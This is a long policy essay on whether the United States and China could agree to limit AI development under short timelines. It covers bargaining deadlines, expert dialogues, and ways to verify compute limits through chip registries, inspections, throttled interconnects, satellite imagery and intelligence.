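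Trade talks provide some evidence that deadlines help negotiators reach agreement. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the negotiating authority the US Congress had granted ran out. But in the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, negotiators let similar deadlines pass, perhaps because they expected Congress to extend them. The arrival of dangerous AI may also be a weak deadline, since forecasters keep changing their predicted dates.

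But bargaining depends most on how long the agreement will bind its parties. States often hold out for years over border settlements, and a cap that kept China behind the United States for decades would be similar, even if the danger were eighteen months away. A six-month pause with a fixed end gives rivals much less to fight over. Short timelines should therefore speed up temporary deals more than lasting ones, and rivals in a hurry could start with a pause that expires.

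A side may also hold out because it expects its position to improve. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, so Washington should not give up its advantage without getting much in return. Officials who want a larger lead over China before they negotiate are reasoning in a similar way. A short timeline may not change their minds if they expect to win before it ends.

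Fearon cautions that economists' models of bargaining give no clear answer when the parties can split the difference instead of choosing between two deals. A deadline doesn't help if states expect that nobody could enforce the result, because, as he also notes, they then won't bargain seriously.

### Seven years of talks

Experts from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington began unofficial talks on AI and international security in October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, or about one every six months, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The talks led to research reports, including three on AI terminology. Shared terms are useful because an alert about "loss of control" will do little good if the two governments understand the phrase differently.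 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading.

Official contacts also moved slowly. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to launch another official dialogue. Even so, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, describes a persistent lack of strategic trust. He recommends that the governments first build on principles they have already accepted, rather than rush into substantive military talks.

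After almost seven years, the experts had a common vocabulary and the governments had a principle about nuclear weapons, but nobody had agreed to limit AI development. We can't tell whether the unofficial talks contributed to the principle. New talks that began from nothing in late 2026 and kept the same pace would reach their fourteenth round in 2033.

This is fairly strong evidence that understanding forms slowly when nobody is in a hurry, but weaker evidence about how quickly it could form. The experts met only twice a year and had no power to commit their governments, and for most of that time few leaders thought dangerous AI was close. With monthly meetings, they could have held 14 rounds in little more than a year, though with less time between rounds to think and consult officials. Officials who negotiate in 2027 can also build on the work already done.

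### Trust or checks?

Rivals may not need to trust each other if each can check whether the other is doing what it most fears. Under the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union could each easily detect a violation and resume their own tests. The first SALT agreements relied on satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors.

The payoffs in Kydd's model give a rough idea of how far checks can replace trust. Without checks, a benign state needs to think the other is at least 50 percent likely to be benign in order to cooperate. If checks stopped nine out of ten violations before they did any harm, 9 percent would be enough.

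But states also need some trust to accept the checks, and Moscow still had too little in the talks on a full test ban. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (quoted by Fearon). Beijing would likewise have to believe that Washington wanted to inspect Chinese data centers only to check compliance.

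Checks also work better for some promises than for others. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously. But inspectors can count chips, so rivals could rely mostly on checks for a promise to limit compute. They would still need a lot of trust for a promise not to use a better training method. Rivals with little time should start with limits on things they can count, provided they can build the inspection tools in time.

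## How long does verification take to build, and what can start first?

Rivals could probably count each other's chips within a year of agreeing to do so, using little more than lists, inspectors and cameras. Checking what the chips are doing takes longer, because data centers hold secrets that neither government wants the other to see, and much of the equipment that could protect those secrets doesn't exist yet.

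To verify a limit on AI, each party declares its chips, keeps them at known sites where the other can count them, and shows that nobody is using them for forbidden work. Both parties also look for undeclared chips and projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long governments would need to put many of the necessary measures in place. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, so they had some reason to hope for short lead times. But they also assumed a rival government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

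### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart thought governments could, in less than a year, set up a registry of AI chips that lists each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips, which carry unique identifiers. If an operator has secretly removed 1 percent of the chips at a site, inspectors who look for only 300 chips have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing, whether the site should hold 100,000 chips or a million.

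Compiling the list of chips is harder than checking it. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

An operator could also move chips between visits. To prevent this, the two sides could jointly watch the fences and gates. Scher and Thiergart thought the two sides could arrange this in under two years. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under their 1987 missile treaty. In July 1988, a month after the treaty came into force, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. But the Americans didn't have their X-ray scanner working at the Soviet plant until 1990.

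A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand a determined government, and expected this method to take two to four years.

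### Checking what the chips do

Suppose inspectors have found all 200,000 chips that a developer declared. They still don't know whether the chips are training a more capable model or only running existing models for customers (inference).

The crudest solution is to switch the chips off, because a chip that draws no power can't train anything. This would also stop services that people depend on, so Scher and Thiergart would keep it for emergencies and transitions.

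A less drastic method works because chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. Engineers could divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. In ordinary training, groups of chips constantly send each other updates to the model's weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a full update is a terabyte. Sending it over a connection that carries ten megabytes a second would take 28 hours, while customers' text would still get through easily. Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining the cables and leaving cameras behind, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon.

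Slow connections would hinder training but not prevent it, because developers can already compress updates more than a hundredfold and send them less often. Nobody knows how much slow connections would hinder training at frontier scale. They would also hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

Inspectors could learn more by repeating some of the work. The operator would record every job its chips performed, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on machines that both sides trust. If the results match the records, too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run.

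If runs were limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the limit would need about 79 H100-years, or 0.08 percent of what a site with 100,000 H100s can do in a year. If all jobs were the same size, inspectors would have to repeat about 3,800 of them to have a 95 percent chance of catching false records that covered that much work. That is manageable because a large site runs a vast number of small jobs.

Finding machines that both sides trust would be much harder. The machines need the model's code and weights to repeat a job. Scher and Thiergart expected that these might become some of a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Each side would have to believe that the machines would not leak its secrets or help the other side fake a result.

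Newer designs try to expose less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data passing through, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later pick a code and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility to be examined, and the operator can't substitute something harmless. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related system that examines random samples on computers with no outside connection. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps on a site's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the site costs, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside the site would probably have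 to be installed in stages.

These verification methods are still being researched. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would need special hardware in the data centers and one further data center that both sides had verified. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, researchers are now developing pilot systems. Amodo works on such methods itself. One is to wipe the chips' memory regularly, which would stop a hidden training run from building up results. In an early test, proving that a single rack had been wiped took about a day and apparently left some of its memory untouched.

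Even perfect checks on the size of training runs would miss some dangers, because developers can make a finished model more capable with further training that uses much less compute, or by letting it run for longer. Scher and Thiergart focused on large training runs partly because such runs are easier to define than dangerous AI.

### Looking for what nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because a government can hide AI chips among ordinary computers or split a training run between several sites. They thought a search might work, though, for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

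Inspectors could also protect whistleblowers, interview employees and track the hundreds or thousands of people who know how to build frontier models or advanced chips. States would add whatever their own intelligence services found. A covert project could still escape detection, but it would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff at the same time.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's lead times for the main measures.

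| Measure | Lead time | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and chip counts | Under 1 year | Declared chips are where their owners say |
| Joint watch on gates and fences | Under 2 years | Declared chips aren't leaving |
| Devices attached to existing chips | 2–3 years, including installation | Where the chips are, and perhaps what they do |
| Location checks by signal | 2–4 years | Roughly where each chip is |
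| Security built into new chips | 3–5 years | Location and use, with less risk of tampering |

If governments started in January 2027, they could be counting chips by the end of that year, but wouldn't have devices on most existing chips until 2029 or 2030. If dangerous AI arrived before then, governments would have to rely on lists, inspectors and slow cables.

These lead times run from when work begins. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in less than two years. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years. The two estimates cover different equipment, but verification was still about as many years away as it had been twenty months earlier.

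### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspection can also put the inspected state in danger. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. When one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

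One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. A state that admits inspectors has to consider what else they might learn and who will use it.

A registry that lets Beijing count American chips would also show it which buildings to sabotage. This reveals little about the largest sites, whose locations are usually public, but more about military computers and small clusters. Access to code is a bigger problem, because an inspector who reads a training program may be able to copy its method, a risk that counting missiles doesn't carry.

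A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American AI labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Someone pointed out in reply that both governments would then know if anyone discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it in secret.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification partly because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But this means rivals in a hurry have to accept more intrusive inspections than rivals who can wait for devices that reveal less. A short timeline gives them a stronger reason to verify, but leaves them with the methods that are hardest to accept. The best early measures are therefore those that reveal a lot about compliance and little else, such as counting chips or limiting the speed of the cables between them.

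### What could start within months

Governments could exchange chip declarations within weeks, before a complete verification system is ready, because large companies know roughly what chips they own. A declaration proves almost nothing at first, but it commits the government to a number that its rival can later compare with sales records, electricity use and inspectors' counts.

A freeze on new clusters could start almost as quickly. Large construction sites are hard to hide, so each side could soon see whether the other was still building. They could tell that known capacity wasn't growing, but not how developers were using the chips they already had. Factories would also keep producing chips, so somebody would have to count the ones in warehouses.

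Resident observers could move in near the largest data centers within months if both governments agreed, as missile inspectors did in 1988. They could confirm that chips weren't leaving and that a site that was supposed to have shut down was drawing no power. They couldn't tell training from inference by watching the building, though they could check that engineers had removed the fast cables between pods.

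Governments could also agree to put new data centers within each other's reach. Plan A would place Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that either side could destroy or seize the other's newest chips if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It would reduce what a cheater could gain, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was complying. The two sides could choose the locations in months, but they would need longer to build there, and the chips they already owned would stay in their own countries.

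In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks these exposed data centers could make a crisis worse. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait. The owner of a data center in Mongolia may feel it has to use the chips before losing them, and its rival may destroy them over a false alarm. Declarations, freezes and observers don't carry this risk, and either side can end them easily, so they seem better to start with.

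Together, the first three could support a pause of a few months. Each side would know roughly how many chips the other had declared, that the other wasn't building large new sites, and that its biggest existing sites had stopped or had slow cables. Neither would know much about hidden chips, but that matters less in a short pause because a covert project has less time to catch up.

### MIRI's draft agreement

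*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a much longer halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until developers knew how to build it safely.

The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, including those that exceeded this limit.

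Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. But a hundred hidden groups of 16 chips could reach the upper limit in 18 days if they could work together efficiently.

Better methods would weaken this cap too. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, then in less than six years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example. At a sixfold rate, it would take about three and a half years. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. This ban is probably the hardest part to check, because researchers can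 come up with ideas without any chips and test many of them on only a few.

Verification would begin with inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices would later reduce the need for visits. If other countries refused to join, the coalition could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues consider global enforcement essential. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

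They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that governments might abuse their new powers. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, but they see no political will to do so. They expect verification to get harder the longer governments wait.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, would let AI keep improving under joint supervision. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, because superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and start again in 2040.

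According to Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips and move about 98.5 percent of them to licensed data centers that both sides could audit. Auditors would also work in the chip factories and check where new chips went. In the early 2030s, the governments would let developers train better models up to a shared ceiling on capability, which both would raise at the same time.

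Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. It would then have to be installed. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so workers would have to bring about 540,000 a day under monitoring to cover 99 percent of them within a year. They would probably install fewer devices than that, because each chip will probably match several H100s by then and one device might cover a whole rack, but no government has attempted anything like it.

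Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself rates some of the core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. He also doubts that the system could work without trust, as its designers intend, because each side would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices and the people who interpret the results. For example, someone would still have to decide whether 5,000 missing chips were a clerical error or part of a covert project.

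His larger objection is that a state needs a reason to want a deal, and monitoring can only show whether it is keeping one. Plan A would attract China by sharing research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also influence the chip supply, and would want something in return for their help.

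A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government would leave AI companies in private hands if it came to believe that superintelligence was close and extremely dangerous. The reader thought few voters would object to a takeover and doubted that a deal with China could work without one.

The plan's designers are not confident that it would happen or last. According to Friedman, individual members of the team give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and their analysis puts the chance of an agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, and a deal made in 2029 has slightly less than an even chance of lasting intact until 2040. Alexander says the danger of collapse is the main reason not to go too slowly, and cites the 2015 Iran nuclear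 deal, which he says barely lasted two years.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, says that engineers still have to develop the equipment that would restrict existing data centers to inference. In it, a member of the team asks for better research on how quickly agreements decay and how the Chinese Communist Party would see such a deal, and admits that the team knows much more about AI than about politics. In the discussion of the scenario, one of the team conceded that a longer halt might be better than Plan A.

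Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. One possible rule would make developers use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. To enforce it, Washington would have to check how American companies were using their chips, which Beijing would also want to know. American inspectors could then test their equipment at home before the two governments had agreed on anything.

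## Can intelligence on data centers stand in for inspection?

Until inspectors and monitoring devices are in place, each government would have to check on the other without its help, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Arms control negotiators call these national technical means. Washington and Beijing already have them, so they could start checking on the day they agreed to hold back. On a short timeline, that is a large advantage over equipment that needs years of development.

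The United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means, mostly satellites, to verify SALT I, the pair of agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, barred both countries for five years from starting to build new silos for intercontinental missiles. It provided for no inspectors. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, so jamming a satellite would break the agreement even if the country had built no new silos.

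The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. A silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, so they counted silos but not missiles in storage. They also set no limit on warheads per missile, partly because nobody could count them from orbit, and both countries added thousands over the following years. Satellites can photograph a large data center as easily as a silo, but most of what rivals would want to limit is inside it.

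### From a rooftop to a number of chips

Epoch AI uses commercial satellite images to do publicly some of what an intelligence agency would do in secret. According to its *Methodology*, analysts learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then look for them in the images. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there, which looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

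From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse with cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the best clue because the massive chillers needed to cool billions of dollars of equipment are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out.

The analysts can also use a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power it can use, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. They count the cooling units and use the number and size of each unit's fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. They then subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights, to get the power available to the computers. On one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of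 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are rougher than that. Product specifications suggest the cooling model could be off by a factor of two, though Epoch AI believes 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, the xAI site in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, while the published figure was 300 megawatts.

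Colossus held about 200,000 chips at 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead. At that rate, a 946-megawatt site could hold about 630,000 chips of the same class. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the true number could be anywhere from 450,000 to 880,000.

The type of chip adds more uncertainty. If each chip needed 3 kilowatts, the same site could hold only 315,000. But if those chips were also 2.5 times as fast, the site would have a quarter more compute with half as many chips. Epoch AI usually can't see which chips a site contains, so it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

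That assumption matters a great deal at Google's Omaha site. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the site at 237 megawatts of power for computers and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Its projection for the third quarter of 2028 is 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power would grow by two-thirds while compute grew 4.5-fold, so an analyst who tracked only power would miss most of the growth in compute.

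Satellites are better at dating construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. A picture from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel didn't near completion until about August. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the pictures gave a more reliable date than the press release. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also show where the rows of computers will go.

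Pictures often can't show who uses a site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from larger companies, often under secret contracts. Photographs alone would therefore not be enough to verify an agreement that limited particular developers.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. This is a lot for a small outside group, but few of the owners were trying to hide their data centers. An intelligence agency would have better satellites, but it would face a rival trying harder to hide them.

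### What a photograph leaves out

Photographs of a building can't show whether the chips inside are training new models or serving customers with existing ones. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat in enough detail to pick out individual buildings, so it might show whether a site that was supposed to have shut down was still running. It would not show what the computers were doing. Scher and Thiergart thought that even with a meter on the power supply, it would be difficult to tell training from other work if a government was trying to disguise it. Images also can't show what researchers have discovered, such as a better training method.

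Small sites are another problem, and estimates differ on how small a site satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart thought a site with 100,000 H100s, or about 120 megawatts, would probably be detectable, but that a state could likely hide one with 5,000. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for an analyst to find without knowing roughly where to look. Intelligence agencies can do better than the publicly available images its study used, but 10 megawatts still looks optimistic for a disguised site. Some of Amazon's ordinary data centers, which the company isn't trying to hide, have no obvious cooling equipment outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

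A government could also divide a project among many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers, each drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could easily afford this even if splitting the work made a training run 30 percent more expensive. It could put the chips in ordinary data centers, since about 500 worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, and AI used less than a fifth of all data center electricity. It also wouldn't need to take power from the public grid. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

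Nobody has yet shown that widely scattered chips can train a frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. But Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers with fast connections between them. A state that owned all 20 sites would be closer to Google's position than to that of volunteers pooling their computers over the internet.

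Small sites will also become more capable. The work AI chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in three years a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Such a site could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example in about a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year over those three years, the run would take about two weeks.

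Koopmanschap and Barten compare three things any limit on AI chips requires: controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become impossible first as the compute needed for a violation falls, yet existing proposals give it less attention than controlling known sites. They see the problem as mostly one of timing. If inspectors can track every new chip from the factory, hidden stocks can't grow after an agreement begins, so inspectors only have to find what a country hid beforehand.

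This is largely why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centers. They add that a rule covering every medium-sized data center would send inspectors into places such as classified government networks, and that most of the buildings would contain no AI chips. They would still monitor data center construction, which may be enough in a less hostile setting, such as a government checking its own companies.

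### Spies, intercepts and sales records

The Soviet biological weapons program shows what a human source can add. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons, and then it ran an enormous secret program to develop them, much of it within an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. Satellite pictures couldn't show whether a plant made weapons, because a weapons plant can look like one that makes vaccines. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

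An engineer at a hidden data center could likewise reveal what its chips were training. But Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the convention came into force. A government that expects dangerous AI in three years can recruit sources and encourage whistleblowers, but it can't count on anyone coming forward in time.

Intercepted communications could reveal who was ordering equipment or hiring staff, but they would probably reveal less about the AI itself than Cold War intercepts did about missiles. A missile being tested had to radio its measurements to the ground, and the other side could listen in. The SALT II treaty of 1979 forbade encrypting those signals if doing so would make verification harder. A training run sends its measurements through cables inside a building. To read them, a rival would probably have to break into the network, and a company that found the intruder couldn't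 easily tell whether it was verifying compliance or preparing sabotage.

Sales records can reveal a project that satellites miss, since even a well-disguised site needs chips, transformers and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' public statements and private documents for signs of hidden sites, and combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites. It cautions that these methods would work poorly on sites that are both hidden, for example underwater, and tightly secured.

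Smuggling makes chip records much less reliable. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that smugglers used foreign shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, public evidence accounted for less than half of the total.

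This leaves a large gap in what Washington could learn from such records. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, judging by Epoch AI's comparison. Smuggled chips bring the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, so the upper estimate is nearly twice the lower one, even before allowing for error in the legal figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries to answer it both by counting chips from every source and by working out how many China's models would need. American agencies may have better figures, but they too would find it hard to notice a few percent missing from a total they couldn't measure precisely.

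### What the plans expect intelligence to catch

MIRI's draft agreement would give intelligence agencies a larger part than SALT I did. Scher and colleagues want member countries' agencies to work with local police to find existing chips, using shipping records, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The agreement would also explicitly support independent US and Chinese efforts to check on each other. But its limit outside monitored sites is 16 H100s, far too few for a satellite to detect. At Colossus's power use per chip, 16 chips draw 24 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. The agreement would therefore depend on records, whistleblowers and local authorities willing to search.

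Scher and colleagues say that reliable monitoring could become impossible because of developments in AI such as wider ownership of suitable hardware and more places that can manufacture it. They want governments to start mapping the world's chips and to avoid building covert data centers even before any agreement. Both steps would be most useful if timelines are short, because they shorten the search that has to follow a deal.

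According to Astral Codex Ten, governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A, but the public record falls well short of that. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in. Governments should do much better because they could demand records that Epoch AI can't see, but reaching 98.5 percent would require a good deal of cooperation or very good intelligence.

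In one branch of the scenario, China starts with about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project of that size would very likely be discovered eventually, even without the lie detectors and better monitoring that the scenario assumes by 2040, though it is less sure of this. The number of sites required gives this view some support. At 5,000 chips per site, the project would need 100 sites. If each site had an independent 3 percent chance of being exposed in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one being exposed that year would be 95 percent.

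A competent government would try to make those chances less independent, for example by telling each site's staff nothing about the other sites or the purpose of the work. The estimate of how much China could hide also includes only chips that China could acquire without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Washington might strongly suspect that China had acquired many more, and would have to decide what to do about it.

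### When the evidence is wrong, or secret

Suppose one of the world's 500 or so data centers above 10 megawatts contained a forbidden project, and analysts had a method that flagged a site with the project 90 percent of the time and a site without it 5 percent of the time (these figures are also invented). They would expect to flag about 25 sites without the project, and any flagged site would have less than a 4 percent chance of containing it. Somebody would have to visit the flagged sites, or the analysts would need separate evidence to narrow the list.

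A false alarm can be hard to disprove. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a military complex in Beijing may hide a data center for AGI research. He acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He also points out, correctly, that a government committed to such a program would try to conceal the evidence. But this means that failing to find any evidence can never clear the site.

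American officials faced a similar problem in 1998, when they suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. They couldn't confirm this or rule it out from satellite pictures. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found mostly empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor.

SALT I produced a false alarm too. In 1973 the United States noticed the Soviet Union building silos of an unfamiliar type, which would have violated the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet officials explained that they were for launch control. The Americans raised the matter in a commission the two countries had set up for such questions, kept watching, and dropped it in 1977. The agreement survived because one more silo couldn't decide the arms race, so both governments could wait. If AI were a few months from automating its own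 research, rival governments couldn't wait four years to resolve a suspicion.

Even when the evidence is right, a government may be unable to show it. In late 1995, American satellites photographed India preparing a nuclear test. The American ambassador showed Indian officials a picture, and India called off the test. According to most accounts, India learned from the picture what the satellites could see. It then hid its preparations better, and its next tests, in May 1998, surprised the American government.

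Disclosing intelligence endangers human sources more than satellites. If only a dozen people know about a hidden training run, an accurate accusation may be enough to identify the person who revealed it. A government that withholds the details to protect its source has to ask allies to take its word, and many will remember the intelligence about Iraqi weapons that Colin Powell presented to the United Nations in 2003, much of which was wrong.

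Commercial satellites have made it easier since 1972 for a government to present evidence, because anyone can buy a picture of a construction site and the government can point to public images without showing its own. Public images can also put pressure on a company. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permit covered only 15. After complaints from residents, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

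### An open country and a closed one

A rival would have found it much harder to learn about those turbines if they had been in China. A plane flew over Memphis to take the photographs, and the local utility had published the location and capacity of the substations. American builders also file for permits that often list generators, blueprints and owners. Epoch AI uses all of these sources, and most of the sites in its database are in the United States. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, so even satellite pictures show less.

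China can therefore learn a great deal about American data centers cheaply online, while the United States has to spend heavily on satellites and spies to learn less about Chinese ones. China would have less reason to accept inspectors, since they would reveal more about its data centers than it would learn in return. The Soviet Union reasoned similarly in 1955, when it rejected President Eisenhower's offer to let each country photograph the other from the air. Satellites later allowed both countries to take many of those pictures without permission.

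The imbalance is less one-sided at the frontier, because American companies have the most advanced models and keep their best methods secret, and permits reveal nothing about either. Under an agreement checked only by intelligence, Beijing might know the address of every large American site and still be unsure what was running there, while Washington would be unsure how many chips China had.

### Promises that rivals could check from outside

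The most suitable promise is a freeze on large new data centers, much like the freeze on silos. A new site usually takes 18 to 30 months from plan to opening, and analysts can spot cleared land, foundations and cooling equipment long before the chips start running. A 40 percent error in the power estimate wouldn't matter, because any such construction would break the freeze. Neither side would need to reveal secret evidence, since it could buy a picture of the site.

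A company that converts an existing building would give less warning than one that builds on empty land. xAI had the first 100,000 chips of Colossus running in about four months by installing them in a former appliance factory. Analysts would therefore have to watch large industrial buildings near strong power supplies as well as empty land, and they might still miss some conversions.

Compute could also keep growing under a freeze on sites. If Google's plans for Omaha are typical, each megawatt will support about 2.7 times as much compute in 2028 as in 2026, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Owners could replace the chips inside existing buildings without any change visible in satellite pictures. To detect these replacements, rivals would have to track new chips from the factory.

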